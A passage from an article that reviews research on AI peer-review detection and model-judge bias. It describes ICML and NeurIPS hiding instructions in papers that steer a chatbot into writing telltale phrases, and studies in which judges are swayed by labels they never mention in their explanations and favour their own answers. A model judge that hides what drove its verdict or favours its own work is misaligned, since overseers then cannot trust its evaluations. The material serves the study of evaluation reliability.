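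Drawing the phrases at random avoids this. Suppose a person's review contains k of the W phrases in the dictionary. The draw has nothing to do with the review, so the chance that a random phrase is among those k is k/W, whatever the reviewer's style. For two different phrases, the chance that both are in the review is

(k / W) × ((k − 1) / (W − 1))

If a review happened to contain 200 of the 170,000 phrases, the chance of falsely flagging it would be about 1.4 in a million. Even if every review contained that many, the expected number of false flags would be about 0.1 among all 79,500 reviews and about 0.07 among the 53,000 under the ban. The 79,500 total is inferred from ICML's statement that 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews.

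ICML's own calculation is far more favourable, with a 0.0001 chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban. The formula gives about the same result if a typical review contains eight of the phrases. Consistent with this, Rao, Kumar and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, tried similar random marks on 38,050 reviews from earlier conferences and found no false flags.

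These probabilities measure only how likely a match is to occur by chance. A match is very strong evidence that a model's output ended up in the review, but it doesn't show how much of the judgement came from the model. Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions, and the penalty was for breaking an agreement.

ICML also tolerated similar traps set by authors, as it had in 2025. In February 2026, it updated its rules to confirm that it would not penalise papers whose hidden text was meant only to detect whether reviewers used models.

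### The objections at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, then adopted hidden instructions. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential. The hidden instructions tell a model to use phrases such as "The claims of the paper", according to The Transmitter.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, which makes some hidden text visible. When he found a hidden instruction in the first paper, he thought the authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He reversed the rejection after finding instructions in a second paper and seeing a discussion on Reddit. Auer fears that other reviewers have made the same mistake without discovering it. He also objects to using hidden instructions this way because it treats reviewers as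 suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, thinks hidden instructions may catch some bad reviews but don't address the larger problems of peer review.

Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, replies that the method works and that researchers were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot. He reports "overwhelming support" for it. The ICML results support his claim that it works. Someone who promised not to use a model also has little reason to complain when the organisers check.

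But the number of people caught doesn't address Auer's mistake, which could have led to the rejection of innocent authors' paper. The NeurIPS organisers tell reviewers who ask about the instructions not to penalise the authors, but this doesn't help when a reviewer never asks. The organisers could warn every reviewer in advance. They say discussing the instructions in detail would make them less effective, but ICML's method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught hundreds of people.

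Secrecy also prevents outsiders from working out the error rate. Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed, and people might well write the phrases that The Transmitter quotes. If NeurIPS used a few common phrases throughout, ICML's calculation would not apply. For example, if two phrases each appeared independently in one in 100 human reviews, both would appear in one in 10,000, or about five of every 50,000 innocent reviews.

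### Can a watermark sway a judge?

The detectors described so far are built to find a watermark, but an evaluator that scores quality should ignore it. If a model judge or reward model scored watermarked text differently from unmarked text while people rated the two the same, the watermark would have created an unintended asymmetry between automated and human evaluation.

Verma and colleagues come closest to testing this. They had a model judge, GPT-4o mini, score the truthfulness of answers from four language models, and watermarked answers consistently scored lower than unmarked ones. A reward model also scored watermarked text lower, and the drop grew with the strength of the watermark. However, these watermarks influence which words the model writes, so the watermarked answers may actually have been worse. For example, Phi-3-Mini refused more harmless requests when its output was watermarked,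 which any user could notice. Verma and colleagues argue that a reward model is equally valid for both kinds of text because they share the same underlying language structure, but only human ratings of the same answers could test that assumption.

A more recent result points slightly the other way. In *Look It Up* (2026), the model judge Gemma 4 was asked which text in a pair of product reviews or social media posts looked more like a person's writing, and it chose the marked text a little more often. That preference could come from how the tokens were chosen, because the unmarked text came from random sampling, while the marked text always used the highest-scoring token after the boost. *Look It Up* also suggests that the mark led to more varied phrasing, which a person might like too.

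In *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024), people and a model judge, GPT-4o, gave marked and unmarked text similar ratings. The judge's scores cover only 20 prompts, too few to rule out a small effect.

Most other studies use a model judge in place of people, which assumes that the judge responds to marked text as people do. *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking* (2023) has a model compare marked and unmarked completions to measure how much the watermark lowers quality. *Mark My Words* (2023) does the same because human ratings are hard to collect at scale, although it acknowledges that model judges have biases. *WaterJudge* (2024) warns that such biases could make its results differ from human ratings. If a judge did respond to something in marked text that people ignore, all of these studies would record that response as a loss of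 quality.

There is therefore little direct evidence either way about text, and apparently none about image watermarks. Character marks would allow the cleanest test because they leave the visible words unchanged, so any shift in the score must come from the codes. Shill and Nandi's detector flagged nearly all human texts after they inserted zero-width characters, which shows that an automated evaluator can respond to such codes, but the detector did not judge quality. Reward models should also be tested. If most of the winning answers in the training data came from a model that watermarks its output, the reward model could learn to favour the watermark's pattern of words, as it could any other cue that accompanies winning.

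### Contesting a mark that nobody can see

A student who gets a bad mark for an essay can reread it and dispute the examiner's reasons, but rereading won't help the student or a teacher check a watermark test score of z = 4.2. Both have to rely on the detector's error rate, so whoever acts on a flag should publish that rate, along with the threshold and the kind of text used to measure the rate.

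The false-positive rate depends heavily on the detection threshold. At z = 4, the green-list test wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. Verma and colleagues tested detection on text from three models and reported false-positive rates of about 4% to 10%, more than a thousand times as high, presumably because they set the threshold lower to catch more marked text.

People without the key can also mistake a model's ordinary habit for a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) examines a method that looks for watermarks from outside by checking whether certain words make a model avoid or favour other words regardless of the earlier text. The method cannot distinguish a watermark from some ordinary preferences that produce the same pattern. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in April 2025 an education company noticed unusual narrow spaces in long answers from two OpenAI models,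 and people took them for a hidden watermark. OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. In 22 of the languages that Nemecek and colleagues studied, ordinary text contains some of the invisible characters that a watermark might use.

Choosing a mark at random can limit false accusations in a way that doesn't depend on how people write. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) uses invisible characters to test whether a developer has trained a model on someone's documents. The owner receives K possible marks, inserts one at random and leaves the rest unused. Later, the owner prompts the model with the first half of each mark and counts how often it produces the second half. If the model completes the inserted mark most often, the owner concludes that it trained on the documents. If the model never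 trained on them, the inserted mark is no more likely than the others to come first, so the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 in K. The owner makes a cryptographic record of the choice beforehand so that nobody can change it after seeing the results.

A classifier has no such guarantee. The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track required authors to write their papers largely themselves, and its chairs enforced this with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. NeurIPS (2026) published the thresholds and several tests. Pangram did not flag half or more of the text in any of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed. But its results depended on passage length. When the chairs had it examine passages of about 100 words instead of 250 to 350, the share of papers with at least 90% of their text flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The chairs used the shorter passages,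 which were less likely to exaggerate the use of AI.

The chairs rejected 178 papers, normally without appeal. Another 123 papers, where the evidence was weaker, could stay in consideration if their authors supplied earlier versions showing how they had used AI. Not hearing appeals saves work, but the chairs would be least likely to discover an error in the cases where they were most confident.

At ICML, an accused reviewer could inspect the evidence by extracting the text of the PDF, finding the instruction and looking for the two phrases in the review. But the organisers did not publish the chance of a false flag until eight days after they announced the rejections, and in their announcement they mentioned human checks but no appeal. Statistical watermarks are harder to open to inspection because anyone with the key could remove or imitate the mark. An independent examiner could instead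 hold the key and repeat the count for anyone who disputes a flag.

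## Which labels and turns of phrase move model judges but leave people unmoved?

Model judges and people can give different weight to a feature that both can see, such as a note saying that an expert wrote an answer. To show such a difference, researchers have to measure how far the note shifts both the judge's score and people's ratings. They have measured the effect on judges far more often than the effect on people.

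### One answer in fourteen versions

Xu and colleagues made both measurements in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects from school mathematics to medicine, and had one of six language models answer each question. They applied seven cues to every answer, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, without changing the facts or the reasoning. Four of the cues are short labels or notes that leave the answer unchanged. A fifth inserts citation markers, and the other two lightly reword the text.

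The table shows how each cue changed the average score from one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the original answers 5.84 out of ten.

| Cue | Favourable version | Shift | Unfavourable version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers | Most rated the answer highly | −0.46 | Few rated it highly | −1.56 |
| Author's social group | An LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | A known extremist | −0.94 |
| Citations | An academic-style reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" markers | −0.79 |
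| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
| Revision | "Carefully revised" | +0.77 | Raw AI output, unreviewed | −0.57 |
| Source | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Neutral and scholarly | +0.17 | Emotive | −0.07 |

Among the favourable cues, only the claim of careful revision raised the score much. All the unfavourable cues except emotive tone clearly lowered it. Xu and colleagues found the same lopsided pattern in all seven judges they tested. On average, the unfavourable cues lowered scores by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before scoring left its average drop almost unchanged, at 0.35 points.

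The effect also depended on the subject. The note about dissatisfied reviewers lowered scores by 2.46 points on one set of common-sense questions but by only about 1 point on medical ones. The "known extremist" label lowered them by about 2 points on the two benchmarks about social situations, and by between 0.55 and 0.77 on the others. An overseer who measured the effect on one subject and used it to correct scores on all of them would overcorrect some and undercorrect others.

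Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score for an answer by nearly half a point even when earlier reviewers had approved. A judge that treated those reviews as real evidence about the answer should have raised the score.

### What the human raters made of the cues

Xu and colleagues argued that if the notes were real evidence of quality, competent people would respond to them too. They tested this in two studies with computer science students. Six judged the changes in length and tone, and three judged the citation markers and the notes about reviewers, social group and revision. Three people rated every pair of answers for factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality.

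Every average passed the equivalence test at the margin of 0.30, on a scale where 3 means equivalent. The lowest average, for the overall quality of answers changed in length, has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.87 to 3.01, so the data are consistent with a difference of at most about 0.13.

That interval reflects uncertainty about the answers but not about the raters. With 250 pairs for each cue, the result probably holds for other answers of the same kind, but three or six students from one field can't show how other people would respond. Xu and colleagues also report only one average for each cue, which combines the favourable and unfavourable versions.

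A bigger limitation is that the people and the judges did different tasks. The judges scored each version by itself. The people saw the altered answer together with the original, and for four of the cues they could see that the wording of the answer was identical. Someone who saw only the version marked "known extremist" might well have rated it lower. Overseers usually see only one version, so the study may understate how much such notes affect them.

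### A direction inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also looked at what happens inside the judge when a cue lowers its score. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. The researchers recorded the activations for the last token before the score, for the original answer and for the altered one, then subtracted the original's activations from the altered answer's.

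They did this for answers that had lost at least two points. For each cue, five directions out of thousands accounted for at least 83% of the variation in the differences. The researchers then chose a single direction, v, to represent each cue.

The direction could have been a by-product of the lower score, so they intervened. While the judge was scoring, they replaced the activations h in one layer with

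h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the change. If v helps to produce the shift, adding it to an unaltered answer should lower the score, and subtracting it from an altered answer should raise the score again.

Adding the direction for dissatisfied reviewers shifted the scores of unaltered answers by 3.43 points, while random directions of the same length shifted them by 0.31 on average. For the unfavourable citation cue, the shifts were 1.62 and 0.21. Directions from the other cues had effects in between, which suggests the cues work partly through a shared mechanism.

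Subtracting the direction was less successful. On answers that the researchers had not used to find it, subtraction closed between 45% and 54% of the gap from the original scores, depending on the cue. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer without the cue closed 9% to 15%. Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is enough to produce the shift, and they leave open whether the judge normally arrives at a biased score this way.

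The same directions can help predict which answers a judge will mark down. The researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict whether the score would fall by at least one point, based on how far the activations lay along these directions in each layer. On three benchmarks not used in training, the probe reached an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o mini, which read only the text of the answer, reached about 0.63. A more complex classifier did better than the probe on benchmarks used in training but fell to 0.75 on the new ones.

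The comparison with text favours the probe, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples and GPT-4o mini was given none. Four of the seven cues use set wording, so a text classifier trained on the same examples might have scored much higher than 0.63. The probe also needs the judge's activations, which companies don't usually provide to people who use their models over the internet.

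### Explanations that leave out the label

Most overseers can't examine activations, but they can ask the judge to explain its verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether these explanations mention the labels that influence the verdicts. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short creative texts, choosing the better text in each pair and briefly explaining why. Below the texts, the prompt labeled each one, for example as the work of an educated or uneducated author. The researchers then swapped the two labels and ran the comparison again.

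They measure how much the judge's rate of picking the first text shifts when the labels are swapped. Suppose a judge picks the first story in 80 of 100 pairs when its author is labelled "educated", and in 30 when the labels are swapped. The shift is 50 percentage points. A judge that ignored the labels would have a shift of zero.

The next table gives the shifts for the creative texts and, in brackets, the share of explanations that mention the label. Positive figures mean the judge favoured texts labelled as recent (2025 instead of 1950), as written by an educated author, or as written by a person instead of a language model.

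| Judge | Date | Education | Human or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) | 16 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 19 (3%) | 7 (0%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 35 (6.5%) | 45 (1.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 74 (13%) | 25 (0%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) | 25 (0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) | 11 (0%) |

Labels for the author's age had a similar effect, with the judges tending to favour older authors. No explanation for a creative text mentioned age. On the factual questions, GPT-4o gave answers labelled "expert" an 18-point advantage over answers from an unknown source, compared with 7 points for answers labelled "human". It never mentioned either label.

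On the factual questions, two judges mentioned education more often, Qwen in 76% of its explanations and Gemma in 58%. But these mentions did not reliably show what had influenced the verdict. Qwen also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma in 25%, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted Qwen's choices by only 3 points and Gemma's not at all.

An overseer who reads a judge's reasons is therefore unlikely to find the cause. The stated reason may be that a story is coherent, and the overseer may reread the story and agree. The verdict then looks sound, even though the judge would have chosen the other story if the labels had been swapped. Swapping the labels reveals this, but an overseer has to suspect the label first.

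Each test used only 100 pairs, so shifts of a few points could be chance, but not shifts of 65 or 74. The six judges are older models, but more recent work suggests that label effects persist, though not always in the same direction. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that a judge from Anthropic gave higher scores to texts whose file names pointed to a rival company's model, while one from Google gave such texts lower scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the most common pattern was for judges to raise their scores for work labeled as their own and lower them for work labeled as another's, regardless of who had produced it.

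### Signals in the rubric

The influential wording can also be in the judge's instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical benchmark with marking criteria written by clinicians. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether answers from four language models met each criterion. A classifier was then trained to predict the verdicts from the criterion, without the question or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. Longer criteria, and those with words such as "fail" and "not", tended to get failing verdicts.

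This alone doesn't show that the judge was at fault, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A teacher can often guess just from reading the exam questions which ones most students will get wrong.

Bagaria and colleagues tested whether the judge was responding to the answers at all by having another model write two answers for each criterion, one that met it and one that broke it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict. It did the reverse in 17.8% of pairs and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest.

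Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answer the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. This is weaker evidence, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions seeing a doctor neither recommends it nor advises against it. The researchers do not claim to have shown that the wording causes the verdicts, and a larger judge might do better.

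Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning can also affect which model judges look harsh and which look lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges mark school essays in Portuguese and English, then had nearly all of them re-mark some of the essays with a paraphrased rubric. About 95% of pairs of judges kept the same order of severity in Portuguese, but only about 78% did in English. None of these experiments gave people the same rewordings, so it is unclear whether human markers would be steadier.

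### Features that did not move the evaluator

Not every automated evaluator responds to irrelevant features. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that scores short written answers about workplace and study dilemmas. Language models check each answer for specified behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a simpler statistical model converts the results into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers with an average score of 3.11.

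Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but left the average score at 3.12. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average to 2.82, although the same trick had raised scores from an earlier automated system by almost a point on a six-point scale. Random typing errors had little effect until they reached about a third of all characters, by which point a person could hardly read the text. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average slightly, to 3.28.

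Vocabulary and sentence structure had a modest effect. Answers rewritten at about a third-grade reading level averaged 2.89, and those rewritten at a first-year university level averaged 3.22, although the rewriting was meant to preserve meaning. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one system. But padding and misspelling had little effect on its scores, which suggests that irrelevant features may influence a judge more when it gives an overall impression than when it checks for particular behaviours.

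Spelling errors may sway people more than model judges. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which spelling errors greatly affected human raters' marks. If spelling is irrelevant to what a test measures, a system that ignores it does better than the human raters.

Sunkavalli's audit shows why such comparisons need people and judges to mark the same material. Sunkavalli examined whether judges show more *halo* than people, meaning that an overall impression of an essay affects the separate marks for qualities such as grammar and argument. The first comparison used judges' marks on Portuguese essays and people's marks on English ones, and it suggested that judges might show more. When both marked the same English essays, the judges generally showed less. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

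The result for severity was clearer. On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient model judges differed by 15% to 33% of the marking scale, while the two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Eleven judges naturally span a wider range than two people, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters after adjustment for the difference in group size.

### Labels that move people too

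Labels also influence people. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) paid online workers to choose between a text written by a person and one written by a language model. The texts were rephrased paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive arguments. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" labels swapped.

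| Task | Chose the human text: no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the same measure that Marioriyad and colleagues used for judges. For people, the shifts are 33, 37 and 32 points. On creative texts, five of the six judges shifted by between 7 and 25 points in response to the equivalent labels, and only Gemma, at 45, shifted more than people did. The texts and tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that "human" and "AI" labels sway judges and leave people unmoved. (Whether judges prefer machine-written text when there is no label is a separate question.)

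Xu and colleagues' finding of equivalence is safest as a claim about people who can see both versions, because their human studies had people compare an answer with a copy of itself. Zhu and colleagues instead had people choose between two different texts of similar quality, where a label can easily sway the choice.

With that qualification, the evidence for each cue is as follows.

| Cue | Effect on model judges | Effect on people |
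|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinions, citation markers, author's social group, claims about revision | Unfavourable versions lower scores | None beyond the margin |
| Slight changes in length | Shorter versions score lower | None beyond the margin |
| Emotive tone | Almost none in the judge with published figures | None beyond the margin |
| Name of the model that wrote the answer | An outdated model's name lowers scores slightly | Not tested |
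| "Human" or "AI" | Most favour "human" | Favour "human", often more strongly |
| Date, author's education or age | Often large | Not tested |
| Author's gender or ethnicity | Small and inconsistent | Not tested |

Only the first two rows show the asymmetry. The largest shifts, for date and education, have no human comparison, and people might well respond to those labels too. Many readers would probably trust a recent answer to a scientific question over one from 1950, and with good reason. To find out, researchers could test people on the same pairs of texts with the labels swapped in the same way, showing each person only one arrangement.

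## Do model judges prefer machine-written text, and do people agree?

When labels state who wrote each text, most model judges and most people favour the one marked "human". Without labels, language models often choose the machine-written text, and do so more often than people do. It is harder to establish whether a model is also biased towards its own writing over that of other models, since it may prefer its own answer because the answer is better.

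### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then wrote their own versions. For the products, the models worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For the papers, they received the full text without its abstract and were told to match the original abstract's length, because their abstracts were otherwise two or three times as long. For the films, they received only the title and year.

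The same five models then chose between the human version and a machine version, which gives 25 combinations of writer and chooser for each kind of text. The models saw each pair in both orders and were not told who had written which version. They were asked to choose a product to recommend, a paper to include in a literature review or a film to buy, rather than a piece of writing. *AI AI Bias* (2024), an early version of the study, instructed the model to pick one product even if the options were "more or less functionally identical".

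Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of text, made the same choices between the human versions and those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Item | Writer of the machine version | People chose the machine version | Models chose the machine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
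| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

People and models clearly disagree about the products. Both tend to prefer GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries to the human-written versions, but the models' preference is stronger. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there is no gap between people and models.

The human figures are the weakest part of the study because they come from only six people, and Laurito and colleagues call this part preliminary. People could also answer that they had no preference, so the 36% for GPT-4's product descriptions may not mean that they chose the human version in the other 64% of cases. Still, a gap of 53 percentage points is too large for these limitations to explain, though they might explain a gap of 12.

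Position bias, a habit of choosing whichever text comes first (or second), can also distort the models' figures. Suppose a model takes the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine version in 90% of the remaining cases. Because each pair appears in both orders, the habit gives each version half of the 80%, so the machine version wins

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%

of the time, although the model prefers it in 90% of the choices that depend on content. Some of the real habits were strong. Llama 3.1 chose the first product in 73% of trials, and GPT-4 chose the first film equally often. But a habit of this kind pulls the result towards 50%, so it makes the models' preference for machine-written text look weaker than it is and can't explain why they differ from people.

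### The dispute over the human judges

Yu (2025) accepted the main finding but questioned what it means in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. The models may be responding to regularities of style rather than to authorship. Human texts, especially those by amateurs, may also be less polished, which would justify some of the preference. Yu asked for comparisons with expert writing and for a more diverse group of human evaluators.

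Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that experts had typically written the product descriptions and abstracts, since shops often hire professionals to describe products and researchers take great care over their abstracts. (Wikipedia volunteers wrote the film summaries.) They had also allowed for differences in polish by defining the bias as how much more models preferred machine text than people did. If GPT-4 simply wrote better advertisements, people should have preferred them too. On style, they replied that it is a mistake to treat a way of writing as evidence about a product, whether or not the model has any notion of who wrote it.

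The reply is convincing about the products, because both versions list the same features and people mostly didn't choose GPT-4's version. It is less convincing about the papers, because a well-written abstract is some evidence of a well-written paper. The reply also depends on the research assistants being a good standard. Both sides agree that a larger and more varied group should repeat the comparison.

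Whichever side of this dispute is right, if companies use models to screen offers and applications, people may have to pay for a model's help with their writing to be considered fairly. Laurito and colleagues call this a "gate tax". *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) raises the same concern about hiring, where applicants and employers may both use language models.

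### Does a model favour its own text?

If the models all prefer the same kind of prose, help from any good model would get an applicant through the employer's screening. But if each model prefers its own prose, the applicant would need to know which one the employer uses.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the data from the original experiments, 21,828 valid choices, to separate these possibilities. The analysis fits

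yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

where yᵢⱼ is the share of trials in which model j chose model i's text over the human one. The overall average is μ, aᵢ is the appeal of model i's writing to every chooser, bⱼ is model j's general leaning towards machine-written text, and eᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The bracket equals 1 when the writer and the chooser are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for one's own text, or own-model premium. With five writers and the same five choosers, it equals the average of the five cases where a model judges itself minus the average of the other twenty. For products these averages are 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 percentage points.

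The premium was −1.0 points for papers and +5.4 for films. Over all three it was +1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin also recalculated it for all 120 ways of matching the choosers to the writers, and 17 of these gave a premium at least as large, so the result could easily be chance. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

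The analysis would very probably have detected a premium of five points, but it could easily have missed one of two or three. The result for films is the least certain, since its interval reaches 12 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question is relevant to its business, though anyone can recalculate the figures from the public data.

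Position bias could have produced a false result here. Llama 3.1's choice depended on the order of the texts in 72% of the comparisons that involved its own product descriptions, but in only 26% of the others. Its own text therefore won only 63% of the time, and the model seemed to have a bias of almost 20 points against its own writing. When it chose the same text in both orders, its own text won 83% of the time, and the apparent bias against its writing became a bias of 1.9 points in its favor.

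### Familiarity or recognition

Żatuchin traces the debate about self-preference to two papers from 2024 that proposed different causes. One cause is familiarity, which researchers measure with *perplexity*. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the perplexity of a text with N tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

where tᵢ is the i-th token and the sum covers all N of them. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between about three equally likely tokens. If the writer had ended with a rarer word, to which the model gave a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 10.

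In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that judges favour text with low perplexity regardless of who wrote it. A model mostly writes tokens it considers likely, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. On this account, self-preference is one case of a more general preference for familiar text.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at identifying their own summaries also favoured them more.

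If models trained on similar data find the same prose predictable, familiarity would lead them all to prefer machine-written text. Recognizing its own text would lead a model to favor that text even more. Models' choices between products, papers and films fit the familiarity explanation better, although they don't test either explanation directly.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both familiarity and recognition as causes of self-preference, and their results favour recognition. They compared how often a judge wrongly passes its own failed work with how often it wrongly passes failed work from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If familiarity were the whole cause, the ratio should fall to about 1 among texts of similar perplexity. On programming tasks, it was still 1.48 among the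 texts that the judges found most predictable. The researchers also asked each judge whether it had written each answer. The ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own answers that it identified as its own, and 0.72 for those it did not.

This is good evidence that familiarity is not the only cause in programming, but on medical questions the corresponding ratio was only 1.03. The evidence that judges favor answers because they recognize them as their own is also incomplete, since a judge might claim an answer as its own because the answer looks right to it.

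### Separating self-preference from poor judgement

A judge should prefer its own answer when that answer is correct and the other is wrong, so researchers often test for self-preference only on questions where the judge's own answer is the worse one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this method overstates the bias. A question is probably hard for a model that got it wrong, so the model may be close to guessing when it judges answers to it. It would then often pick a bad answer no matter who wrote it.

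They therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, kept the better answer in the comparison, and measured

Δ = P(judge picks its own bad answer) − P(judge picks the other model's bad answer)

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own bad answers 65.4% of the time and other models' bad answers about 42% of the time, a self-preference of 23.3 points. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B picked its own bad answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more often than it picked other models' bad answers. On news summaries, which Panickssery and colleagues had also studied, GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than those of other models.

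Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was strongest in larger models, particularly Qwen models. For summaries and other open-ended tasks, however, model judges had decided which answer was worse, so people might not reject the answers labeled "bad".

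Pombal and colleagues avoided that difficulty by using tasks where a program can check each criterion. Twelve models judged their own and one another's work, one criterion at a time. When the criteria were simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, nearly all the judges were slightly more likely to pass their own failures than those of unrelated models, but the difference was clear for only two. On programming tasks, eight of the twelve clearly favoured their own work, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. That ratio overstates the bias, because GPT-5 judged 97% of all criteria correctly and very rarely passed other models' failures. GPT-5's mistakes may also be harder to spot because it is a strong programmer, but its ratio was still about 14 among the answers that were hardest for the judges to assess.

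*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for answer quality by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. Bias is the number of places higher a model ranked its own answer than the other seven judges did on average. If a model ranked its answer third and the others put it fifth on average, the bias is +2. The average bias was +1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest.

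A small part of this effect is arithmetic, because a judge that moves its own answer up the ranking has to move others down. If the judges agreed on everything else, each would only need to move its own answer up by about 1.07 places to produce the figure of 1.22. The effect was smaller in simulated conversations between doctors and patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

### Hidden and stated authorship

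*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* includes a blind experiment that removes differences in style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. But some models made better selections than others, and some judges gave higher scores overall. After the researchers adjusted for both, the average advantage was 0.18 points, and it fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when a prompt described it as the judge's own instead of another model's.

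The researchers take the blind result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. That inference is doubtful, because Wataoka and colleagues' explanation concerns the wording of a text, and in this experiment the wording came from the same list for everyone. The experiment is better evidence that a judge does not favour its own choices when it has no label and no prose to recognise.

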